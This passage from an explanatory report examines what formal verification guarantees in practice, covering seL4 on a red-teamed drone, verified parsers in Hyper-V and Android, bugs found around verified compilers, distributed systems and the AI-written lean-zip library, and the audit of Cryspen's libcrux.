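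The team wrote a tool called Trusted Build, which generates the software's configuration and glue code from the model. On seL4, Trusted Build relies on CAmkES, a platform for building systems from components. CAmkES also produces a list, in a language called capDL, of every object and capability that should exist at start-up. The initialiser, the first program to run after the kernel starts, reads the list and creates everything on it.

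Three sets of proofs support this process. One component calls a function g in another through a generated stand-in, f, which sends a message, waits for the other component to run g, and returns the answer. For this kind of connection, CAmkES generates a proof that calling f has the same effect as calling g directly. It also generates a proof that the capDL list matches the design, meaning that if you group the objects by component and draw an arrow wherever one component has authority over another, you get exactly the arrows in the CAmkES description. Finally, the researchers proved that the initialiser creates what the list specifies, though they proved this for a detailed model of the initialiser, not its actual code.

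The evidence for the finished helicopter was therefore very uneven.

| Part of the helicopter | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Machine-checked proofs |
| Capabilities at start-up | Proof that the list matches the component design |
| Initialiser | Proof about a model of it |
| Glue code between components | Proof for remote function calls, but not for shared memory or event signals |
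| Trusted Build | Mostly unverified |
| Encryption, communication, mission manager | Ivory's memory safety, without a proof of correct results |
| Network component | Careful engineering in ordinary C |
| Flight computer's operating system (VxWorks) | A commercial product without a proof |
| Linux, camera and Wi-Fi | None, apart from isolation |
| Security of the whole system | An informal argument |

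The team accepted the weaker entries for two reasons. Boeing needed VxWorks because of the flight computer's hardware, and that computer was connected to the outside world only through the mission computer. An attacker who took over the network component could alter or inject messages, but the crypto component would reject any that failed its checks. Both reasons are sensible, but they make the system's security depend more on the part of the mission computer that authenticates commands, which nobody had proved correct.

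### What the red team found, and what it could not find

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing facility in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, and flew its route autonomously while under cyberattack. One attack started from a USB device like those maintenance staff use to store flight data. The device carried a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. Another attack started in the camera software, as if a supplier had delivered it with malicious code inside. That code tried to change the route so that the helicopter would enter simulated forbidden airspace. The attackers had root access to the camera's virtual machine from the start. They compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

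Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, praises the finished vehicles highly. In the formally verified components that the team assessed, "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises were identified". The proofs and the Ivory language were supposed to prevent these kinds of fault.

According to the same report, the red team got one of the aircraft to violate its geofence because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. Draper doesn't say whether this was the helicopter, whose geofence Fisher and colleagues describe as proved functionally correct, but either way the case shows that a geofence can meet its specification and still let the aircraft out. The red team also found that people who were not experts in the tools sometimes thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

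The communication faults were the most serious. For nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications, the red team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. DARPA had decided early on to leave much of communications security out of the programme, and none of the tools was claimed to provide proven cryptographic protection. In an earlier version of the drone's software, written in the memory-safe language Ivory, the red team found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Memory safety doesn't prevent this, because the software handles the repeated message without any error.

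These findings are hard to reconcile with some of the programme's own statements. Cofer and colleagues write that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, and they quote the red team's praise but not its list of remaining problems. DARPA states that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". The red team's report also covers ground vehicles and does not show which vehicles had which communication faults, so Cofer and colleagues could be right about the aircraft if they counted only faults within the programme's scope. Even so, their paper alone gives too favourable an impression. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that nobody broke the isolation between components.

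Even for isolation, a failed attack is limited evidence. It shows that skilled people with the source code, root access on the inside and six weeks could not find a way out. That is much better evidence than most software gets, especially since the same team had taken over the original helicopter within an hour. But the tests did not cover physical attacks or hardware faults, and they could not rule out a flaw that would take more than six weeks to find.

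The red team's results also cannot show how much the proofs contributed. In the same retrofit, the engineers separated the components, added authentication, rewrote critical code in a safer language and installed a verified kernel. Nobody tested the same design on a good unverified kernel, and that design might well have survived six weeks too. The proof is valuable because it covers attacks on the kernel that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. The red team was most useful for testing what the proof doesn't cover, and it found the problems there.

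### Demonstrations since 2017

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it, but nobody succeeded. Attackers could crash the camera's virtual machine, but the ground station could restart it. The drone could not fly during the event for safety reasons. Air Force Magazine does not report how many people tried or for how long, so the result adds little to the earlier tests, in which the attackers had six weeks and root access.

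DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) presents the most detailed recent work, a project by Collins Aerospace (formerly Rockwell Collins) and its partners. They want ordinary software developers to be able to use these methods, with tools that recheck the design whenever it changes and proofs about components written in Rust. The intended user is the US Army's Launched Effects programme for a family of small, relatively cheap drones that soldiers launch from tubes.

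In September 2025 the team reported its first result with RapidEdge, the Collins software that lets several drones carry out a mission together. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that RapidEdge ran unchanged in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission, with one real computer board connected to simulated aircraft. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for using more than one was still in development, so two of the RapidEdge applications ran outside seL4 on the simulation system.

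Cofer lists strong isolation and a smaller attack surface among the benefits. But with only one virtual machine on seL4, the project had reached roughly the first step of the helicopter retrofit, which Klein and colleagues say adds no security by itself. An attacker who broke into that machine would control all the mission software in it. In later phases, the project plans to add a firewall, a monitor for unusual behaviour and a separate virtual machine for new, less trusted functions. These would make much better use of the kernel. Hatcliff (2025), whose group develops the project's code generator, describes the new version of the drone's infrastructure as experimental.

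The kernel's proofs have since been extended to newer hardware. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, having already proved functional correctness and integrity. The board in the RapidEdge demonstration has this type of processor.

The largest aircraft in this line of work is the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that the US Air Force already operates. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June that the Air Force would apply formal-methods tools to it in a project lasting about 24 months, until around mid-2027. The tools derive models of a program's behaviour from existing code and check them, partly to shorten the 12 to 18 months that testing a software upgrade can take. The announcement does not mention seL4, and the project may improve the Reaper's software considerably without running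 it on a verified kernel.

There is much less evidence from everyday use than from demonstrations. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2018 that seL4 was in use in aerospace, in autonomous aviation and as a platform for internet-connected devices, but they named no products. DARPA says that HACMS tools have moved into government and industry, but does not name a military aircraft that uses seL4 in regular service. The helicopter was a real aircraft with a person on board, but the red team described the final HACMS vehicles as research prototypes. They do not show how the design holds up through years of upgrades, new equipment and staff changes.

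## What do verified parsers protect, and where does the protection stop?

On the HACMS drone, an attacker who controlled Linux could still send any message to the crypto component. Isolation has to leave some channels like this open so that components can work together. The first code to handle an incoming message is usually a parser, which checks that the bytes follow an agreed format and extracts the parts the rest of the program needs.

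Handwritten parsers have a poor record. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro et al., 2022) notes that faulty input checking came third on a 2020 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The paper also cites a missing length check in Linux's code for TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. Developers added the check in 2019, about 20 years after the file entered the kernel.

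Parsers also suit verification because a format is much easier to specify exactly than the purpose of a whole program. Any string of bytes either fits the format or doesn't. Still, not every project verifies its parser. The archive parser in lean-zip, a compression library with proofs, was left unverified.

### From a format description to C

EverParse, a parser generator from Project Everest, takes a description of a format and generates C code that checks whether data matches it. Programmers write the description in 3D, a language that looks like C's type definitions with added conditions. Microsoft Research's blog post *EverParse* uses a list of messages as an example. The list starts with a size field, whose value can be at most 1,024, and the messages after it must fill exactly the number of bytes it specifies. Each message starts with a tag that determines whether it is an "init", "query"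 or "halt" message.

From this description, EverParse generates a function called CheckMessages, which takes a pointer to the input and the input's length. The function returns false if the size field is 2,000, if the size field is 100 but only 60 bytes follow, or if a message has an unknown tag.

EverParse translates each description into F* and gives it two meanings. One is a mathematical function that takes a string of bytes and returns either a failure or a value. The other is a procedure that reads the bytes from memory. Swamy and colleagues proved, once for the whole 3D language, that the procedure accepts exactly the inputs on which the function succeeds, apart from any extra checks that the programmer writes as code. They also proved that it never accesses memory it shouldn't. F* then specialises the procedure to each format, and KaRaMeL, the unverified compiler that HACL* also uses,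 translates the result to C.

F* also checks the arithmetic in the description. Suppose a format has two unsigned 32-bit numbers, and the second must exceed the first by at least 17. F* rejects a description that only requires "second − first ≥ 17", because if the first number is 5 and the second is 3, the subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,294 and the condition holds. F* accepts the description once the programmer adds a condition that the first number is no larger than the second.

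People still have to get two things right. The proof holds only if the caller passes the correct input length, so a caller that passes a length of 500 for a 100-byte buffer can make the verified parser read past the end. The format description may also be wrong. *3DGen* (2024), a paper on using AI to write 3D descriptions, notes that the description is "still subject to audit".

### Why the parser reads each byte only once

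Hyper-V is Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, including those in its Azure cloud. To avoid copying network packets, a virtual machine (the guest) and the host can exchange them through shared memory. The guest can therefore change a packet while the host is checking it.

Suppose the host has to copy a packet into a private buffer of 1,500 bytes. It reads 100 from the packet's length field and correctly calculates that the packet will fit. The guest then changes the field to 60,000. The host reads the field again to get the number of bytes to copy, and writes 58,500 bytes past the end of the buffer, into the host's kernel memory.

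Programmers call this a double fetch. EverParse's proofs rule out double fetches in the generated code by treating the input as a stream with permissions. Reading a byte uses up the permission to read it, so F* rejects any code that reads the same byte twice. The guest can still change the packet during the check, but it gains nothing, because the host reads only one version of each byte and the guest could have sent those bytes in the first place.

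The guarantee ends when the parser returns. If the surrounding C code then reads the length from shared memory again, it may get a value the parser never checked. For packets in shared memory, the Hyper-V team therefore attached small pieces of code, called actions, to the format description. The actions copy the contents into the host's private memory during the same pass that checks them, and the rest of the program uses the copy.

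The Project Everest Team reports that Microsoft's engineers would not deploy the parsers without protection against double fetches. The researchers had to add this protection to their proofs quickly to meet product deadlines.

### The network switch in Hyper-V

The parsers protect Virtual Switch, which carries packets between virtual machines and the network. Its main part runs in the host's kernel, so a malicious guest that exploits a bug there could take over the host and its other virtual machines. In some newer cloud services the guest doesn't trust the host either, so the team wrote parsers for both sides.

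Swamy and colleagues described the formats of nearly 100 kinds of messages in four protocols. The descriptions contain 137 structures, 22 types whose layout depends on a tag, and 30 lists of permitted values. EverParse turned these 5,026 lines of descriptions into more than 23,000 lines of C in 82 seconds. The product team allowed at most 2% more processor time per byte. The new code met that limit, and in some configurations it was slightly faster than the old code because it avoided some copying.

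Writing the descriptions was harder than generating the code. Some of the protocols were proprietary and had changed over many years, and often the existing program was the only record of a format. The Everest team calls this work "specification archaeology". The researchers read the old code, tested old and new parsers against each other, and sometimes had to decide what the format should be. For instance, one message type had allowed padding before its contents. The engineers considered this wasteful in packets that had to be fast, so the new description forbids it.

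Such work probably exposed faults in the old parsers, but Swamy and colleagues don't say how many. They say only that Microsoft's security evaluation looked at past and open bugs that the new parsers fixed or would have prevented. Without a list of those bugs, outsiders can't tell how much the new parsers improved security.

The evidence about the new parsers is better. A separate security team reviewed and fuzzed them and found no bugs in the parsing code. The Project Everest Team reports that by 2025 the code had run in production for five years without incident, and that nobody had ever patched the generated C by hand. The developers are reporting on their own work here, but the code runs in a commonly attacked part of Azure, which is a demanding test.

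Several of Microsoft's fuzzers stopped being useful because the verified parsers rejected nearly every input, so the fuzzers no longer exercised the code behind the parsers. The researchers then helped the fuzzing teams use the format descriptions to generate valid messages. Attackers can send valid messages too, so the code behind the parsers still needs its own testing or proofs.

### Nested data, signed data and phones

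*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from the fairly flat Hyper-V formats to CBOR, a compact binary format for the kind of data that web programs send as JSON. CBOR arrays can contain other arrays, to any depth. A parser that calls itself at each level uses more memory the deeper it goes, so an attacker can exhaust it with deeply nested input.

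Their parser, EverCBOR, avoids this by counting the items still to come. The count starts at 1. For each item, the parser subtracts 1 and adds the number of items directly inside it. For [7, [8, 9]], the count goes to 2 at the outer array, 1 at the 7, 2 at the inner array, 1 at the 8, and 0 at the 9, which means the input is complete. F* checks that this method gives the right answer. The claim about memory is based on the structure of the code instead, because the logic they used can't express stack usage.

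CBOR also allows several encodings of the same data. The number 10 can take one byte or two, and the entries of a map (a table of keys and values) can come in any order. This is dangerous when a program signs the bytes, because an attacker may be able to re-encode a signed item so that the program does not recognise it. The CBOR standard therefore defines a stricter form, in which numbers use as few bytes as possible and keys are sorted. Ramananandro and colleagues gave the first proof that every item has exactly one encoding in this form.

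They then built a verified library for signatures in COSE, a standard for signed and encrypted CBOR data that vaccine certificates use. The library combines their parser with signature code from HACL*. The theorem covers both and guarantees that if the library returns a message's contents, the signature on those contents is valid for the given public key. This is a much stronger guarantee than a correct parser alone provides. However, the library rejects COSE messages that do not use the strict encoding, even where the standard allows them. EverCBOR also lacks support for floating-point numbers. It took about half as long as QCBOR, a widely used unverified library, to look up entries in a large map, but about 70% longer to read a huge nested array.

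These projects all generate new code from a specification, whereas *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a proof about a parser that Linux developers had already written. The parser is a deserializer in the Linux kernel's driver for Binder, which Android apps use to communicate with system services and which runs on more than three billion devices. It turns bytes from an app into objects that the kernel can use. The developers had rewritten the driver in Rust, but a memory-safe Rust program can still panic, which means it stops when it meets a condition it can't handle. An app that can make the kernel panic can crash the phone.

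In August 2026 Klaus's company, Runtime Verification, proved that the deserializer returns either a valid object or an error code for every input, and never panics. The company's tools translate the Rust code into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. AI systems write some of the proofs, and Lean checks them all. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes an earlier use of the same approach on cryptographic code.

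The proof covers a slightly modified version of the driver. The original stores several kinds of object in the same 40 bytes and uses a tag to tell them apart, which the translation tool could not handle. The team replaced this part with a plain array of 40 bytes and added compile-time checks that every field is in the same position as in the real kernel. The proof also takes one fact about the sizes of data types as an axiom. Both gaps are small and clearly documented.

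"Never panics" is still a narrow property. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* describes an earlier fault in the same driver, in which badly timed operations could corrupt memory and crash the system. The fault was in code marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the Rust compiler's checks. A proof about the deserializer's return values doesn't cover such faults.

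Similar proofs can also guarantee less than they seem to. Runtime Verification has since proved that a Rust parser for USB camera data never has undefined behaviour. Unlike the Binder theorem, that theorem does not rule out the parser running forever.

### A valid message can still do harm

In April 2026 an attacker stole $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. Runtime Verification's blog, *Correctness Is Not Optional*, explains that the attacker compromised an outside service that vouches for messages, which then signed a forged one. The program holding the money accepted the message and paid out, as its designers intended. A verified parser would also have accepted the message, and so would a verified signature check, because the signature was genuine.

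The missing property is authorisation, which means that the system carries out a request only if a stated policy allows the sender to make it. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* adds the policy to the format description itself, so a forbidden request fails to parse, just like a garbled one. This works as long as the system identifies the sender correctly and the policy is good. KelpDAO's loss came from trusting a single service. A policy requiring signatures from two independent services would have forced the attacker to compromise both, and a proof could have established that the program enforced that policy.

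The program behind the parser can also misuse a field that the parser correctly accepted. In Swamy and colleagues' description of TCP headers, actions copy two timestamps into a record. One is the sender's clock reading, and the other repeats a reading that the receiver sent earlier, so that the receiver can measure the delay. If the programmer swapped them, the receiver would calculate delays from the wrong timestamp, but the C code would still pass every proof. The proofs establish that actions are memory-safe and change only the permitted locations, not that they store the right values.

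To rule this out, someone has to prove that the consumer is functionally correct, with the parser's guarantee as a precondition. The COSE library has such a proof for signatures. For Binder, the maintainer asked for a similar guarantee that when the driver cleans up after a message, it undoes exactly what it did when translating the message's objects. Klaus lists this as the next target, and it involves a larger part of the driver than the deserializer.

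Finally, two programs can read the same message differently. Suppose a gateway checks requests before passing them to a server, and a request contains the key "role" twice, first with the value "user" and then with "admin". If the gateway uses the first entry and the server uses the last, an ordinary user gets administrator rights. EverCBOR rejects maps with duplicate keys, so using it in the gateway would stop this attack.

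Standards can cause the same kind of disagreement. COSE's official text forbids two particular header fields from appearing together, but Ramananandro and colleagues found that the machine-readable schema published with it allows the combination. If one team verified a parser against the text and another verified one against the schema, both proofs would be valid, but the parsers would disagree about some messages.

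The gateway needs a proof covering both programs, showing that the server reads the same values as the gateway from every message the gateway accepts. The easiest way to get this is to generate both parsers from one description. If there are two descriptions, someone can prove them equivalent, as the Everest team does when it reorganises a description. A proof about one program's parser and serializer (the code that writes messages) is not enough. *VUPER* (2026), a verified parser and serializer for a compact telecommunications format, states correctness as a round trip, in which the parser recovers what the serializer wrote. If both halves swapped the same two fields, the round trip would still succeed, and the mistake would show up only when the program exchanged messages with a different implementation.

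## Where have faults been found in systems with verified parts?

Most of what is known about HACL* and EverParse comes from their developers, so it is unclear how hard others have looked for bugs in them. Between 2011 and 2026, outsiders looked for bugs in a verified compiler, three verified distributed systems and a verified compression library. They found faults every time, but none contradicted a proved theorem.

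### Random programs against a verified compiler

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version probably had a bug. This method only works if each program has a single correct result, which is hard to ensure because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined. Csmith avoids them by analysing each program while generating it and by adding checks that run with the program.

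"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler, including the verified compiler CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong code.

One of CompCert's faults involved a function that returns the value of "-1 <= (1 && x)". The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, both greater than −1, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's compiled version returned 0, evidently because it compared the two values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

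This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, which processes the C source before the verified part runs. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions between numeric types.

Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. When a function needed a lot of stack memory, CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The instruction has 16 bits for the offset, so the offset can't go below −32,768. The model left out this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that turns instructions into bytes, would reject such values, and it did. Yang and colleagues also mention a few crashes, without saying which part of CompCert caused them.

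Many of the bugs in the other compilers were in the middle end, which rewrites programs to make them faster. In GCC, a widely used C compiler, 49 of the 79 bugs found were there. CompCert's optimisations are proved correct, and Csmith found no middle-end bugs in CompCert in about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no bugs that produced wrong code.

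### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even if some crash or the network loses messages. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and building a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets and cuts off disk writes halfway.

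Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the glue code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Verdi had eight of these, Chapar three and IronFleet none. Nine of the eleven could make servers crash or hang. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them in a client's text, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its glue code used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data.

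Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's code ensures that a request takes effect only once, even if the network delivers it twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed because the specification didn't require it. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. They added a comment to the code to clarify the limit. The other bug was in an example client for Chapar. The client asserted a condition that it had just checked, so the assertion could never fail.

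The last three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. Two of them together made the build tool accept any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The IronFleet package contained a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed when it started. The build tool read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported the crash. The third bug made the verifier report no errors when the user interrupted a check.

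The researchers turned the seven-line experiment into a general test for specifications. A tool disables random pieces of the code and runs the verifier again. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require what that code did. Their complete set of tests detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

A search lasting more than eight months found no mistakes in how the systems with verified parts implemented their protocols. By contrast, a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

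One of the 11 bugs classed as shim-layer bugs was actually in code that the proof assistant had generated from verified source code. If a Verdi server crashed and came back more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server had to list every request the returning server had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for each entry and ran out of stack memory, which crashed the leader. As other servers took over as leader, the returning server could crash each of them in the same way. The proof covered which list the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

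### A compression library that AI agents wrote and proved

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, February 2026) announced lean-zip, a verified version of zlib, a compression library embedded in very many programs. Kim Morrison, a colleague of Lean's chief architect, de Moura, had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, rewrite zlib in Lean and prove theorems about it with minimal human guidance.

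Its main theorem states that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data. De Moura explains that the AI chose the size limit only because it was enough to complete the proof. By March the limit had disappeared from the publicity. De Moura's talk slides, *Lean* (2026), describe the code as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

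In April 2026, Gopinathan had another Claude agent attack lean-zip, and the agent found two bugs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions covering compression, two kinds of decompression and three kinds of archive. It also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib.

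The first fault was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip tried to read that amount without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The usual unzip program checks the recorded size first.

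The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. For 100 bytes of data it correctly reserves 124. But the runtime stores the sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 after 2^64 − 1. If n is 2^64 − 1, then:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23

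The runtime reserves only 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then tries to read n bytes from the file into that space. Everything it reads goes past the end of the reserved block and can overwrite other data.

The sum wraps around only for the 24 largest values of n. A ZIP file with one of these as its stated size causes the overflow, while a stated size of a few exabytes only exhausts the memory. The archive reader could have prevented both failures by comparing the stated size with the file's real size.

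The overflow affected every version of Lean up to that point. The developers fixed it in a release on 14 April (Lean, 2026). The runtime now reports that it is out of memory, and the developers also added checks that stop the program if similar calculations overflow.

De Moura had argued that verified components can be combined safely if each is proved against a shared specification, because the combination is then "guaranteed correct by construction". The archive reader and the runtime had no shared specification, so nothing required the archive reader to keep n below 2^64 − 24.

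Users of lean-zip can also bypass the verified code. The project's README, kim-em's *lean-zip*, describes the library as Lean bindings for zlib, an interface to the original C code. Its examples call `Zlib.compress` and `Zlib.decompress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress` and `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle`. Someone who copies the examples would apparently run the C library, which the theorem does not cover.

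### Does proof work where it is applied?

Gopinathan concludes that "Verification works where it is applied", and the places where the faults occurred seem to support this.

| Place of the fault | CompCert | Three distributed systems | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code around the component | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Specification or model of the processor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 | 0 |
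| Language runtime | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code generated from proved source, but outside what the proof covers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not stated | A handful of crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Code that breaks a proved theorem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The record of HACL* looks similar, with most of the user-reported bugs in its C stubs and two errors in its specifications.

However, the zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look, because they are partly true by definition. If a program misbehaves despite a valid proof, the fault has to be in the specification, the tools or something the proof assumed, and a careful researcher will list it there. For example, Fonseca and colleagues counted Verdi's stack overflow as a shim-layer bug, although the function that crashed came from verified source.

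CompCert provides the best evidence on whether proved code has fewer bugs than similar code without proofs. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with random programs, was designed mainly to find bugs in the middle end, where CompCert has its proofs. It found middle-end bugs in every compiler tested except CompCert. The random programs left out floating-point numbers, strings, recursion and several other features of C, so the study provides little evidence about how CompCert handles those.

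The evidence from the distributed systems is also good, but the comparison between verified and unverified systems is weaker. Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the verified prototypes themselves, whereas a large number of users reported the bugs in the unverified systems. The unverified systems are also much bigger and have many more features. Fonseca and colleagues therefore warn against comparing bug counts directly.

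The lean-zip experiment provides the least evidence about proofs, because its fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the original data back. As a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site, pointed out, a bug in the proved part would be an input that can't be recovered after compression and decompression. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't produce, and those make up most of what an attacker would send. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the application code, but that is probably due mostly to Lean as a programming language. The Claude agent, which didn't know about the theorems, attributed it to Lean's type system.

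The search was also short. Sixteen fuzzers ran for 19 hours. If each used one processor core, that is about 300 hours of processor time, and the search for faults in CompCert used about 170 times as much.

None of the studies gives enough information to calculate the number of bugs per line on each side of the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues come closest. The three systems they studied total 108,000 lines, including proofs, which never run. They report that the interface components typically have only a few hundred lines, so those components had many bugs per line. This may be partly because the systems were research prototypes, each with custom glue code that a commercial team would probably have tested more thoroughly.

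Published cases aren't a random sample either. People who find a bug in verified software have something to publish, while those who search and find nothing may never write about it. This makes verified software look worse than it is. On the other hand, specification errors are hard to notice, because the code passes its proof and often its tests. The gap in IronFleet's specification had no visible effect, because the code did more than the specification required. The studies probably missed more errors in specifications than in glue code, where a bug often crashes the program.

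Recorded faults in the proof tools themselves may also become more common. The software writer Hillel Wayne's newsletter, Computer Things, calls them "so much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong". The proof tool Lean then had two notable cases within three months. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix an hour after the report, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault in a string-handling function, rather than the kernel, that made a nonsensical proof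 appear to pass.

Wayne could still be right about honest mistakes, since a mistaken proof would be accepted only if it happened to trigger one of these bugs. The risk is greater when a person or an AI is searching for anything the checker will accept. Checking important proofs with several kernels is one defence, because a disagreement reveals a bug. A June 2026 Lean presentation lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

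### Is "a bug in a verified program" a fair headline?

When bumbledraven (2026) shared Gopinathan's article on Hacker News, many readers objected to its title. The commenter ctmnt wrote that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proven code and that the bug in the runtime didn't justify the title. Another commenter compared the article to announcing that a test suite had proved a program free of bugs, then reporting a bug in a file the tests didn't cover. A third said that a bug in Java's runtime isn't a bug in every Java program.

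Gopinathan replied that in a verified system "it's fair to consider the entire binary a fair target". A buffer overflow in the runtime can still let an attacker steal a user's bitcoins. Gopinathan also pointed out that the archive reader is part of lean-zip, so at least one of the bugs was in the library.

People had the same argument about the distributed systems in 2017. Jones (2017) posted a passage about the 16 bugs from the study's abstract to a system safety mailing list. Faria (2017) replied that the passage "might be a bit misleading" on its own, and added that eight months of searching had found no protocol bugs.

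The objectors are right that Lean proved a theorem about two functions, not about a whole program. But the headline's exaggeration started with lean-zip's promoters, who announced a proof "that the code is correct" in their slides without naming the property or the functions. Even Gopinathan's article first describes the code under test, including the archive reader, as "purely the verified code", and only later explains that nothing had been proved about the archive reader.

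The headline is a fair answer to those slides, but it would be unfair as a criticism of the proof. An engineer who read it that way might waste time rechecking the theorem instead of the archive reader. Gopinathan's standard is the right one for someone opening a ZIP file from a stranger, because that person runs the archive reader, the decompressor and the runtime together.

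## What happened when outsiders audited a verified cryptographic library?

Lean had checked the theorems about lean-zip, but the normal build of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, accepted a false lemma without checking it. An outside auditor found the lemma, along with wrong specifications and many ordinary bugs. The audit led to a public argument about what "formally verified" had meant.

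Libcrux is written in Rust and has two kinds of verified code. For older algorithms, it uses code from HACL*, which a research tool converts to Rust. For newer ones, such as the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA, Cryspen's developers write the Rust themselves. A tool called Hax translates their code into F*, where they state and prove what the code does.

*Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a function that reduces a number modulo 3,329. Hax turns each addition and multiplication into an F* operation whose precondition is that the result fits in its type. F* must prove every precondition, so a function that passes cannot overflow. The developers then add a contract requiring that, for inputs between −2^26 and 2^26, the result lies between −3,328 and 3,328 and leaves the same remainder as the input. Early on, this work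 led Cryspen to a timing bug in its own code and then to similar bugs in other ML-KEM libraries.

Cryspen also maintains hpke-rs, which implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to someone's public key. The messaging app Signal and the group-messaging library OpenMLS depend on hpke-rs.

### A fallback for one Arm instruction

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code produced different keys from the same seed on two Arm machines, an Ampere server running Alpine Linux and an Apple computer. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* gives the critics' account. It comes from Symbolic Software, the company of Nadim Kobeissi, who carried out the later audit.

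The cause was libcrux's fallback for a processor instruction that XORs two numbers and rotates the result, so that bits pushed off one end reappear at the other. SHA-3, the hash function that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on, uses this operation repeatedly. Some Arm builds cannot use the instruction, so the fallback performs the rotation as two shifts. According to the security vendor Miggo, one of the shifts received the second input instead of the XOR of both inputs.

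For example, the XOR of the 8-bit numbers 1 and 0 is 00000001, and rotating it right by one place should give 10000000. The faulty method returns 00000000 because its right shift drops the 1, and its left shift, which should put the 1 back at the other end, acts on the 0 instead.

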